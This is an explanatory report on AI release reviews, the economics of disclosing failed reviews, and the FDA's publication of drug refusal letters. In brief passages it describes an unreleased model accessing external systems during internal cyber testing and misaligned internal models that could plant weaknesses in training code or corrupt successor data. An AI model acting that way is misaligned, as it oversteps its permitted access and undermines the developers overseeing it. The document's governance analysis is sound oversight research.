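# Public records of refused, withdrawn and deficient AI releases

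## What an AI release review is and what happens when a release fails it

In a deployment review, a developer or an outside body runs checks on an AI model and decides whether it may go into use. The developer is the company that trained the model, and for the most capable models it usually makes the decision. Its staff run evaluations, which test what a model can do or how it behaves under stated conditions, and compare the results with thresholds in the company's own safety policy. If the results are bad, the company may withhold the model, postpone it, release it in a restricted form, or release it anyway. No institution collects these decisions in a standard form. A negative review record is a structured account of one such decision and the reasons for it. Judging whether making these records public would improve oversight requires knowing what a review involves, what paperwork it produces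 and who gets to read it.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reviews its models under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and Anthropic, which makes Claude, works under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Each company wrote its own policy and can rewrite it. Other large developers have similar documents. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The shared features it lists include conditions for halting development, a timetable for evaluations and some arrangement for accountability.

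### One review, step by step

Suppose OpenAI wants to offer customers a new model. Its framework covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical if it opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For example, a model reaches High for biological and chemical weapons if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningfully more help in making a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021.

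Staff first run automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. They try to get the model to do everything a determined attacker could make it do, which is called elicitation. They use the strongest settings, the best available tools, and a version of the model that almost never refuses dangerous requests. OpenAI still treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do.

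The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or it can ask for deeper work, such as laboratory studies or attacks on the model by human experts. If the model has reached the High threshold, staff also need a Safeguards Report, which covers each way the harm could happen, the protections against it, how well they work and how much risk remains.

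The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or different conditions of release. Outright refusal is not one of its listed options, and the group aims for recommendations that disrupt as little as possible. A bad review at OpenAI should therefore lead to conditional approval more often than refusal. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, appoints the group's members, makes the final decision, and may decide without the group. The board can reverse the decision.

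OpenAI brings in outside testers if it judges that a release warrants deeper testing and if suitable testers are available. It expanded this part of the process in November 2026 by signing agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, these evaluators will get access to internal material such as source code, monitoring systems and checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the publication terms that Apollo announced. Under these terms, OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals weaken its report. thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but objects that the arrangement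 falls short of an earlier pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give outsiders the same access as employees.

If the decision is yes, OpenAI publishes a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards at release.

Anthropic also issues system cards with its models, but it puts its overall judgement of risk in a separate Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and how to proceed with release. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the same risk anyway, the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report. Outside review is required only if the trust asks for it, or if the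 report both covers a model that can automate AI research and omits information a reader would need to judge the risk.

Reviews have also begun to move earlier in a model's life, so a model can now fail one before anyone has proposed to release it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages (research, use by OpenAI's own employees, and release to others) and a safety review before a model advances from one to the next. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should need structured safety documentation even to continue a major training run.

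### Five negative outcomes

OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. It contains rules on accepting risk that the older framework lacks. Together with Anthropic's policy, the two OpenAI frameworks imply roughly the following paperwork.

| Outcome | What the developer does | Documents | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|---|
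| Refused | Decides against releasing the model it reviewed | Internal test reports and the reasons for the decision; no system card | The developer |
| Delayed | Postpones release until it has more evidence or better safeguards | The same internal file, sometimes with a public announcement | The developer; the public sees only the announcement |
| Released with restrictions | Limits who may use the model or what it will do, or adds safeguards | Safeguards Report and system card | The developer holds the full report; the system card is public |
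| Withdrawn after release | Takes the model back from users | No standard withdrawal notice; perhaps a revised risk assessment or an incident file | The developer, and a regulator where the law requires a report |
| Released despite a known deficiency | Accepts a risk or fault that the review found | Written justification (OpenAI) or an account of risks against benefits (Anthropic) | The developer holds the full version; the public gets a summary or redacted text |

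Often it only becomes clear later whether a release was delayed or refused. OpenAI gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model that it holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. That is a delay for now, but if the model never comes out, it will turn out to have been a refusal, and the company's rules do not require it to announce the change.

Restricted releases are much easier to study because a product exists and the developer has to explain it to users. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI publicly rated an earlier model, Astra, as Critical in cybersecurity and set out stronger safeguards for its release.

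OpenAI and Anthropic commit to less documentation for models they hold back than for models they release. The OpenAI governance framework commits the company to writing down why it accepts a model's risk, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It makes no such commitment for risks the company declines to accept. A record should still exist, since under the OpenAI preparedness rules the company documents the advisory group's decisions and reasoning, and employees may request a summary. But OpenAI's promise to publish results applies to major deployments, so it does not cover a model that the company does not deploy. Similarly, Anthropic's Risk Reports cover released models and certain models in internal use, so they could omit a model that the company trained and then shelved altogether.

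A private file also depends on the people who keep it. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, and OpenAI's reply that the team still exists. Outsiders had little way to check either account.

Both companies provide for releasing a model despite a known deficiency, since no model is free of risk and somebody has to decide how much to accept. OpenAI's framework also lets the company lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. Overall risk must not meaningfully rise, and OpenAI's protection must stay stronger than the rival's. OpenAI must also publicly acknowledge the change, which is an unusual requirement for a decision to weaken safeguards.

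### Refused models that stay in use

A company that decides not to release a model may still use it within its own organisation, which is called internal deployment. Under the preparedness framework, a model with High biological capability needs safeguards against misuse before it goes to outside users, so staff can continue to work with a model that does not meet the standard for customers. The rules are stricter for High cyber capability, where large-scale internal use requires protection against the model's own misbehaviour, and for Critical capability, where safeguards apply during development.

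*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) explains how a model could do harm even if no customer ever used it. Developers use internal models to write training code, generate training data and run evaluations. A model that was misaligned (pursuing aims its makers did not intend) or that an intruder had tampered with could plant weaknesses in that code or corrupt the data used to train its successors. The paper also points out that existing rules in California and the EU touch on internal use without specifying what developers should disclose about it.

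Anthropic partly fills the gap. If it determines that an internal model could pose risks of sabotage or automated research well beyond those it has already analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. However, the duty starts only when the company itself makes that determination. A record of a negative review should specify whether the model was refused for public release, for selected customers, or for the company's own engineers.

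### Review failures and incidents

A review failure is a finding that a model fell short when someone examined it before release. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside what it was permitted to do. One episode can involve both. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports an incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing.

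OpenAI handles incidents through a separate response plan, under which staff investigate the cause and work out whether the law requires a report. For models under EU law, however, a serious incident can oblige the company to revise its earlier risk assessment.

A full record needs to list both the models refused release and the incidents caused by released models. A hypothetical developer reviews twenty models, refuses two and releases eighteen, three of which later cause incidents. Someone who read only the incident list would see three failures but not know whether the reviews had ever stopped a release, while someone who read only the refusals would see two cautious decisions but not know what the reviews had let through. With both lists and the total of twenty, a reader can work out that one in six of the released models caused an incident. Nobody would know what the two refused models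 might have done in public, though their behavior in internal deployment could give a hint.

Real figures are harder to use. ITPro reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI and alleges 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Even if the court accepts all 80, we cannot tell from the number alone how many involved models that had passed a review, or how many reviews OpenAI carried out.

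### Private decisions without an application

Drug regulation contrasts sharply with AI release review. In the United States, a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves its application. If the agency declines, it explains why in a complete response letter, which is dated, written outside the company, and applies to a specific product. The agency also knows how many applications it received.

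In most AI refusals, the developer reviews its own model, with no application and no refusal letter. Outsiders do not know how many models it considered, so they cannot calculate a refusal rate. They also cannot be sure why a model was withheld. A company might shelve a model because it costs too much to run, or because a better one is nearly ready, and describe the decision as caution. It might also stop a dangerous model and say nothing. A public record of AI refusals would therefore have to make each refusal an identifiable event before it could publish anything about it.

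### What better oversight would mean

"Improve oversight" is too vague a goal to test. Charnock and colleagues list three benefits of openness about internal models: more effective external oversight, better safety practices and greater trust. People can come to trust a developer more without that developer becoming any safer, so a rise in trust would not show that a record works, but three more concrete results would.

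A public record might help regulators and buyers make better-informed decisions. This benefit counts only if the record contains something the system card did not and changes what somebody does, such as which company an inspector looks at or which model a hospital chooses. But Charnock and colleagues would protect trade secrets and security by giving the public summaries and reserving sensitive details for regulators and trusted third parties. That could serve a regulator well while giving the hospital little new information.

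Public records might help developers repeat fewer mistakes. Evidence of this would be one company avoiding a fault that another had found and described. Outside scrutiny can uncover faults. Charnock and colleagues cite David Rein, a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. This shows a benefit of giving outsiders access, but not that publishing the findings would have helped anyone else. Publishing security flaws can also help attackers.

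Finally, a record might help hold developers to their own rules, by allowing each decision to be compared with the policy in force on that day. This is hard because the policies change. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that the first version committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The current version commits it to delay only in certain competitive situations, such as when it has clear evidence that it leads the field, though the company says it may also pause in others.

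Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was revising its framework after Astra had neared the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, so the revision does not prove bad faith. Because the rules can change, a record has to name the version that the reviewers applied. Anthropic already commissions an outside check of its own procedural compliance about once a year. The reviewer can confirm that the right people approved a Risk Report, but is not asked to judge whether they should have approved it.

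## What economic theory predicts about publishing bad results

A public record of failed reviews would be unnecessary if developers already had good reason to publish their failures. Economists have studied a similar problem since the early 1980s, in which a seller knows how good its product is, the buyer does not, and the seller decides what to reveal. They found that under certain conditions the seller reveals everything, including the bad news, even when no law requires it. AI developers meet few of those conditions. But developers who are forced to publish whatever they find may decide not to look very hard for problems.

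### Why silence can count as bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a monopolist who sells closed boxes, each holding from zero to 100 apples. The seller knows the number, and the buyers know that he knows. He may be vague but may not lie. If he says nothing, buyers conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have said "at least three" and charged more. For the same reason, they take "at least six" to mean exactly six. He gains nothing by being vague, so he reveals the exact number.

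The same reasoning works for AI models. Suppose a safety test gives each model a score from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), every score is equally likely, and customers pay in proportion to the score they expect. Everybody knows that every developer has run the test. If no developer published its score, customers would value each model at the average, 0.5, so any developer with a score above 0.5 would do better by publishing. Once those developers have published, the remaining models have scores between 0 and 0.5, so customers value them at 0.25, and every developer above 0.25 publishes too. Customers then value the remaining models at 0.125, then at 0.0625, and this process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a developer with a score of 0 has no reason to publish.

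Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result with a salesman who has several pieces of data and can conceal any of them but can't falsify them. The buyer assumes that anything missing is as bad as it could be, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism". The salesman can then do no better than disclose everything.

Grossman concluded that where disclosure costs nothing, a law against lying is enough. He thought a broad duty to disclose could do harm. Buyers who suffered a loss would sue, claim that the seller had left something out, and search its records for proof. Sellers would protect themselves by disclosing enormous amounts of material, much of it irrelevant, and buyers would struggle to find the facts that mattered. However, he admitted that his result fails when disclosure is costly, and advised treating his policy conclusion with "extreme caution". He also accepted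 that a broad law could help buyers who have no idea what to ask. A hospital choosing an AI model is probably in that position, since it would not know which of the developer's internal tests to request.

### Where AI breaks the assumptions

For unravelling to work:

- readers must know that the developer holds a result;
- they must be able to check what it publishes;
- publishing must cost the developer nothing;
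- readers must be able to take in all the results;
- they must assume the worst when a result is missing, and be able to make the developer pay for it.

Outsiders rarely know which results a developer holds. Without a list of the models under review, a customer cannot tell an untested model from one that failed. In Milgrom's analysis, however, the buyer can in effect verify the seller's statement "I have reported everything I know". Milgrom suggested a version in which the buyer does not know how much data exists, but did not pursue it.

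According to Brundage (2026), outsiders also lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety and security claims are accurate. Unlike a count of apples, a safety score depends on how hard the testers tried to make the model misbehave. Grossman proposed warranties as a substitute for proof when a product's quality is difficult to verify. For example, a carmaker that cannot prove its cars are well built can promise to pay if they break down. Warranties would not help much with harms as large as those in OpenAI's thresholds, because a promise to cover such losses is hard to believe.

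Publishing can also hurt a developer, since detailed results can give away trade secrets or show attackers where to aim. Smith's lecture notes, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, pair unravelling with a 1983 model by Verrecchia in which disclosure is costly. With the safety scores above, suppose publication costs a developer 0.1. Developers with scores below 0.2 stay silent, and customers value silence at 0.1. A developer with exactly 0.2 is indifferent, because publishing also leaves it with 0.1. A fifth of the results therefore stay hidden, even though everyone knows that every developer has tested. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) examines costs that vary at random and finds full unravelling fragile. If an equilibrium with some hiding is also possible, the equilibrium without hiding fails a test economists use to check whether an unexpected but believable message would upset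 it.

Readers may not have time to read every result, even when all of them are available. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can absorb only a few results, and the salesman reports the best few. Suppose a developer runs 20 tests whose scores fall at random between 0 and 1, and publishes the top three. Those three will average about 0.9, while all 20 will average about 0.5. Milgrom's buyer can correct for this because he knows how many tests there were and assumes that every missing score is no better than the worst one he sees. A reader who does not know whether the developer ran three tests or 20 cannot make that correction.

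Silence does not always mean failure, either. To (2005) shows that mediocre senders can gain the most from announcing good news, in which case announcing it makes a sender look bad. A developer with a strong reputation might therefore not publicise a pass on an easy test.

Perhaps the biggest problem with applying this theory to refused models is that they have no customers. In both 1981 papers, the pressure to disclose comes from buyers who pay less when the seller keeps quiet. If a developer shelves a model, nobody is deciding what to pay for it. The company may still care what investors, regulators and future customers think, but they can't draw conclusions from its silence unless they know the model existed. Unravelling is therefore much more likely to reveal faults in models on sale than to reveal refusals.

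### When readers cannot tell whether a result exists

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would move their company's share price without changing its future earnings. In his model, investors do not know whether a manager has any information, so a manager with bad news can keep quiet and appear to have no news. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988) analyses the same uncertainty and also finds that managers disclose only part of what they know.

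Take the safety scores again, but now each developer has a result with probability q, and customers cannot see which developers do. There will be a cutoff, t. Developers with scores above t publish, and those with scores below it stay silent. Out of all the models, a share 1 − q has no result, and those models are worth 0.5 on average. A share qt has a result below the cutoff, and those are worth t/2 on average. Customers see the same silence from both groups, so they value a silent model at the weighted average:

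[(1 − q)/2 + qt²/2] ÷ [(1 − q) + qt]

A developer whose score is exactly t must do equally well by publishing or by keeping quiet, so this average has to equal t. Rearranging gives

qt²/2 + (1 − q)t − (1 − q)/2 = 0

and the solution is t = √(1 − q) ÷ (1 + √(1 − q)).

| Chance that a developer has a result (q) | Cutoff (t) | Hidden results per 100 models | Share of silent developers hiding a result |
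|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 21 | 29% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 25 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 22 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 9 | 90% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | None |

As testing becomes more common, silence looks more suspicious and the cutoff falls. But the number of hidden results rises until 75% of developers have a result, because there are more bad results to hide. It then falls, but when 90% have a result it is still slightly higher than when 50% do. A campaign for more testing could therefore increase the number of hidden failures if nobody could see who had tested.

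Now suppose a public register lists every model that has gone through a review, without giving the results. Of 100 models at q = 0.5, the register lists 50. Customers know that each of those 50 has a result, so for them q is 1 and hiding no longer pays. The 21 hidden results come out, and customers value the 50 unlisted models at 0.5. Real readers would be less sure that every review had produced a usable result. If the register raised their confidence only from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoff would still fall from 0.41 to 0.24, so developers would hide about a quarter of their results instead of two-fifths. **Publishing the bare fact that a review took place therefore reduces what a developer can hide.**

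The register would have to record reviews automatically, because a developer that could wait for the score before announcing a review would announce only the reviews that went well, and customers would know no more than before. The register also would not help when developers hide results because publication is expensive, as in the example where a fifth of results stayed secret even though everyone knew they existed.

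*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), on evaluators who work inside AI companies, discusses this kind of minimal disclosure, including an exit clause that lets the developer block the findings but still requires it to publish the purpose and dates of the engagement. The paper warns that a bare notice doesn't tell the public what the evaluators found, and could create a false sense of security if people took participation as proof of good practice. Customers in Dye's model would instead assume that blocked findings were bad, and the arithmetic above depends on that assumption. If hospitals or journalists read "independently assessed" as praise, the register could reward a developer for hiding a failure. An entry stating that the developer had blocked the findings would be harder to misread.

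### How forced disclosure can reduce testing

The discussion so far has left out a developer's choice of whether to test. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, included that choice and found that sellers will test and disclose the results if disclosure is voluntary, but may not test if it is mandatory. Under voluntary disclosure, a seller that has not tested cannot prove it. Customers suspect that it is hiding a failure, so if the test is free, it may as well run the test and publish the result. Under a mandate that everyone obeys, a seller that publishes nothing must not have tested, so customers have no reason to think it worse than the average seller.

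In the safety-score example, customers value an untested model at 0.5. A developer that tests and must publish gets a score between 0 and 1, which also averages 0.5. Testing therefore brings no average gain, and even a small cost is a reason to skip it. Under voluntary disclosure with q = 0.5, customers value a model with no published score at 0.41. A developer that tests can publish any score above 0.41 and withhold the rest, which brings it 0.59 on average, so it would pay up to 0.17 for the test.

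The same objection applies to a register of reviews. If the register gets developers to disclose every result, a developer can avoid exposure only by not holding a review.

But more testing is not always worthwhile. In the example, a developer that tests ends up 0.09 above the average value and one that does not ends up 0.09 below it. These gains and losses cancel out, so the money spent on testing does not benefit society. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, distinguishes mere foreknowledge from information that can raise the value of what is being sold. He concludes that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information and that mandatory disclosure is socially desirable for sellers. Buyers, however, may need the freedom to keep silent, because otherwise they might not look for useful information at all. Since AI developers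 are sellers, his article is better evidence for a mandate than against one.

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, show how mandatory disclosure could still leave society worse off. In their model, each firm can pay to find out how much harm its product will do. Under voluntary disclosure, firms hide bad results, and customers cannot fully infer them from silence because a silent firm may never have tested. This makes testing more attractive, so more firms test, and more find and publish good results. Customers then buy more of the products that turn out to be safer than expected. Voluntary disclosure is better if this benefit outweighs the damage from hidden bad results and the tests are not too expensive; otherwise, the mandate is better.

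A mandate reduces testing in their model but does not end it, because a firm that knows its product's risk can adjust the price. Suppose a product costs nothing to make, customers' valuations are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the expected harm to each customer is either 0 or 0.4 with equal probability. A monopolist that tests earns 0.25 per potential customer if the harm is 0 and 0.09 if it is 0.4, an average of 0.17. Without a test, customers assume a harm of 0.2 and the firm earns 0.16. Testing therefore earns the firm 0.01 more on average, even when it must publish the result. This incentive is small, but it shows that testing stops entirely in the simpler example only because a developer's earnings there rise in a straight line with its score.

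It is unclear how far this result applies to AI. In the economic model, the harm falls on customers, who can decide not to buy, whereas a biological weapon made with an AI model's help would kill people who were never customers. The argument for voluntary disclosure also relies on spreading good news, while a negative review record is meant to reveal bad news. Both differences weaken the case for leaving disclosure to the developer. But when the possible harm is this large, each test that a mandate discourages is a greater loss, because a developer cannot act on a danger it does not know about.

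### Compulsory tests, repairs and liability

The objection would disappear if developers had to test anyway. Polinsky and Shavell agree that if the government could perfectly regulate what firms find out, it should also make them disclose it. But the government regulates this only partly. American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes but not to test whether the smoke is toxic.

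AI testing leaves even more room to do the minimum. A law can require a developer to test a model for biological capability, but it is much harder to require its staff to try their best to elicit that capability. A developer that feared publication could put little effort into the required test and report a reassuring score. The mandate would then lower the quality of tests but not their number, and a register that only counted tests would not show the change.

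It also matters who designs the test. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) predicts that if sellers choose what information to provide, simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate the market. It also finds that a planner could get better information and reduce wasteful testing costs by raising the standard for certification. Harsher punishment for concealment is a less certain remedy. In the model in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2018), a firm may be fined for hiding a result, and stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting (publishing only the results that suit the firm) but also makes the firm search less.

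Developers also have reason to test so that they can find out what to repair. Suppose a developer can bring any model that scores below 0.5 up to 0.5, at negligible cost, before it publishes. The average published score rises from 0.5 to 0.625, so the developer will pay up to 0.125 for the test even under a mandate. Now suppose the original failure is also public, and customers therefore value the repaired model at only 0.4. The developer would then repair only models that score below 0.4, and the test would be worth 0.08. Developers will therefore test less if the public punishes them for problems they have already fixed.

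Some AI faults, such as weak safeguards, can be repaired in this way. But a developer that can neither remove nor contain a danger has little to gain commercially from proving that it exists. A mandate would most discourage tests for such dangers, and the public would most want to know when a system fails them.

The effect of liability depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes however careful it was. Polinsky and Shavell find that mandatory and voluntary disclosure then have the same effect, because customers expect compensation and so ignore the risk. The company still uses what it learns to set prices that cover the damages it expects to pay. Under a negligence rule, the company pays only if it took too little care. Companies in the model take enough care to escape liability, so customers bear the remaining harm and the objection to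 mandatory disclosure applies again.

The problem is worse where liability depends on what a company knew. Suppose that releasing a model after a score below 0.5 adds 0.1 in expected damages, and releasing an untested model adds nothing. If half of all tests come out below 0.5 and the developer releases the model regardless, each test adds 0.05 in expected damages on average, on top of the cost of running it. Cheap repairs would solve this problem, because the developer would fix a model with a bad score before releasing it. So would a rule that held developers responsible for whatever a reasonable test would have found.

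In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) argues that liability for harm is an inadequate way to govern frontier AI and in some respects "actively perverse". He finds this especially disturbing because society relies so heavily on developers to discover the risks. He proposes regulating AI before harm occurs, with government bodies or neutral experts empowered to investigate.

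### Applications to AI since 2025

Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to AI but have not settled how much a mandate would deter testing. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) treats AI as a "market for lemons", in which buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones, so sellers of bad ones profit. It uses partially informative labels to imitate suppliers who advertise favourable benchmarks and under-report limitations and safety risks.

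It also draws on evidence from older markets, where unravelling is often incomplete. When nutrition labels were voluntary, makers of good products disclosed but makers of bad ones often did not. Mandatory labels made the bad attributes visible, which shifted demand and improved welfare. Public report cards on healthcare providers influenced providers and patients, but they also led providers to favour patients who were likely to do well, a practice called risk selection. An AI developer could similarly choose its safest models to send for review.

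The nutrition evidence supports mandatory disclosure, but it is of little use for judging whether a mandate deters testing. A food company can measure the sugar in its cereal cheaply and with near certainty. An AI developer may need weeks of expert work to discover a dangerous capability, and can more easily decide to skip that work.

Banks tend to game regulators' stress tests, and *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) suggests that AI firms might similarly have considerable leeway to shape the information they share, or to ignore safety procedures that conflict with profit. Drug inspectors can enter a factory because the government has already decided what drug companies must do. Governments have yet to decide what to regulate in AI, so they do not know what information they have a right to see. The paper adds that economists lack a robust account of trade secrecy, which makes it hard to say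 how much a developer should keep confidential.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) offers a way to study some of this by simulation. One of its proposed case studies is a transparency rule under which a regulator exposes part of what AI providers keep private, including internal evaluation results. In another, a provider promises to devote a set share of its effort to safety, and the regulator later checks and penalises it if it has not. The paper only sketches how both would fit into the simulation. A useful version of the transparency case would have to let providers run fewer or weaker tests once they knew the results would become public, because that response is the rule's main drawback.

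## What happened when drug regulators published their refusals

Economic theory predicts that companies will hide some bad results when outsiders cannot tell which results exist. Drug regulation offers a way to test this. For decades the FDA kept most of its complete response letters confidential, so companies could choose how to describe a refusal. The FDA began publishing the letters in 2025.

There is good evidence of what companies omitted when refusals were secret and nobody could check their accounts, but much less evidence of what changed once refusals were published, partly because the FDA has stopped and restarted publication. Neither period shows whether forced disclosure discourages testing, because companies need trials to win approval for a drug and so cannot avoid bad results by declining to test.

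### What companies said about 61 refusals

FDA employees used the agency's confidential files to measure the omissions. *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (Lurie, Chahal and colleagues, 2015) covered all 61 applications for drugs with a new active ingredient that first received a complete response letter between August 2008 and June 2013. The researchers split each letter into separate statements about seven subjects. If the FDA found a drug unsafe, ineffective and badly manufactured, its letter would yield three statements.

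They then looked for matching press releases on company websites, through internet search engines and in the database where listed companies file reports for investors (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2015). A press release matched a statement if it covered the same issue. This table is based on counts reported in *FDA Researchers Make Case for More Transparency When Drugs are Rejected* (Gaffney, 2015) and *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions* (Karst and Torrente, 2015).

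| What the FDA told companies | Number | Made public by the company |
|---|---|---|
| That it would not approve the application | 61 | 50 (82%) |
| At least one reason for a refusal | 61 | 37 (61%) |
| Individual reasons, all subjects | 687 | 93 (14%) |
| Reasons concerning safety | 150 | 22 (15%) |
| Reasons concerning efficacy (whether the drug works) | 191 | 30 (16%) |
| That it wanted a new clinical trial | 32 | 19 (59%) |
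| That more treated patients had died | 7 | 1 (14%) |

For 24 of the 61 letters, the public learned none of the FDA's reasons. In 11 cases (18%) the company issued no press release, and in 13 (21%) it issued one that matched nothing in the letter. The letters gave about 11 reasons each on average, and the 37 press releases that matched any of them covered two or three.

Lurie said that the companies' press releases were typically accurate but incomplete, according to Managed Healthcare Executive. The companies behaved like Milgrom's salesman, but an investor reading a press release, unlike Milgrom's buyer, did not know how many problems the letter listed.

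Doshi (2015) points out in *The many problems of the research enterprise* that no company released its letter. If the theory of unravelling applied here, the companies with the mildest letters would have published them first. Fear of helping competitors may partly explain why they didn't.

Karst and Torrente, writing on a blog for drug-industry lawyers, called the statistics largely uninformative because the study did not establish how many of the 687 reasons mattered to investors, or how many of the companies had to report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Karst and Torrente also suspected FDA staff of arguing for a policy the agency already wanted.

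The objection weakens the 14% figure. Lurie's team did not expect a short press release to cover everything in a letter, and some of the reasons may have been trivial. A request for a new clinical trial, which can delay a drug by years, is much harder to call trivial, yet companies did not mention 13 of those 32 requests. The finding on deaths is the most troubling, though it rests on only seven letters.

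Companies disclosed even less about refusals that came earlier in the process. A refuse-to-file letter tells a company that its application is too deficient for the FDA to begin a full review. Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues examined 103 of these letters in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (2021) and found that companies had announced 16. Companies had made public 35 of the FDA's 644 reasons, or 5%. About 84% of the FDA's reasons concerned scientific deficiencies.

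Perhaps companies announce more of the later refusals because investors expect a decision and would notice if they heard nothing. An investor may never learn that a company submitted an application too poor to review. Dye's model predicts this kind of difference. An AI model that fails an internal test months before anyone has mentioned a launch is closer to the refuse-to-file case, so 16% may be a better guide than 82% to the share of such failures a developer would announce.

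### Fifteen years between proposal and publication

The FDA considered publishing its complete response letters (CRLs) long before it did so. In 2010 its transparency task force proposed disclosing each refusal, and the letter itself, as soon as the agency sent it. Companies replied that the letters contained confidential information and that the FDA could not lawfully release them without permission. According to BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*, Bausch+Lomb warned that publication could expose the design of its trials, but GSK supported the idea if the FDA gave strong protection to sensitive details.

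The agency did not adopt the proposal. Scott Gottlieb, a later commissioner, blamed the work of removing secrets from each letter rather than the industry's objections. He wrote in a post that redaction would take a lot of "people power". Josh Morrison, an advocate of publication, cites the post in Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*.

In BioSpace's *FDA’s radical transparency policy for rejections runs into legal uncertainty* (2026), Elizabeth Jungman, a former FDA chief of staff, says she and her colleagues discussed letting companies review the redactions and appeal before publication, but decided that the agency did not have the staff. An employee who failed to redact a trade secret might also have faced criminal charges. She thinks the FDA later solved the staffing problem by giving companies no chance to negotiate.

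In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 letters, all for applications it had since approved. It cited the Lurie study to justify the release, and also claimed that firms kept making similar mistakes because they could not learn from each other's refusals.

A second release in September was more important. The FDA posted 89 previously unpublished letters for applications that were still pending or that companies had withdrawn. It promised to publish new letters promptly after sending them, with company names. When it approved a drug, it would also release every earlier refusal of that application.

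### Why the first batch was misleading

All the letters in the July batch concerned drugs that were later approved. Readers could learn what a company had needed to fix, but not what had kept a drug from ever being approved. Many of the letters were already public. Debevoise's *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026) explains that the FDA had often released them in some form with the papers for the approved drug, and that the July release mainly put them in one place.

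The Lurie study gives a rough idea of how many refusals are left out when the FDA publishes only the letters for drugs it later approved. In a table that Pink Sheet (2015) reproduces, the FDA had later approved 25 of the 61 applications, while 36 were pending or withdrawn. Publishing only the letters for approved drugs at that point would have omitted 59% of the refusals. Companies had disclosed at least one reason for refusal for 17 of the 25 approved applications (68%) and 20 of the 36 others (56%). That difference could easily be chance, but the figures give no evidence that companies disclose more about the drugs whose letters would be omitted.

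A selected batch of letters can also give a false picture of why drugs are refused. Suppose the FDA refuses 100 applications, half because of faults in a factory and half because the drug is unsafe or does not work. Factory faults are easier to fix, so 40 of the 50 drugs with factory faults later win approval, compared with 10 of the other 50. An archive limited to approved drugs would hold 50 letters, 40 of them about factories. Readers would conclude that factories cause 80% of refusals when the true figure is 50%.

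BioSpace's *Published FDA rejections point to manufacturing, data gaps as key stumbling blocks* reports the main statistical analysis of the published letters. Analysts at Jefferies, an investment bank, found that more than half of refusals involved manufacturing concerns. The archive held nearly 350 letters by then, over 200 of them from the July batch, so most still concerned drugs that later succeeded, which could affect the result.

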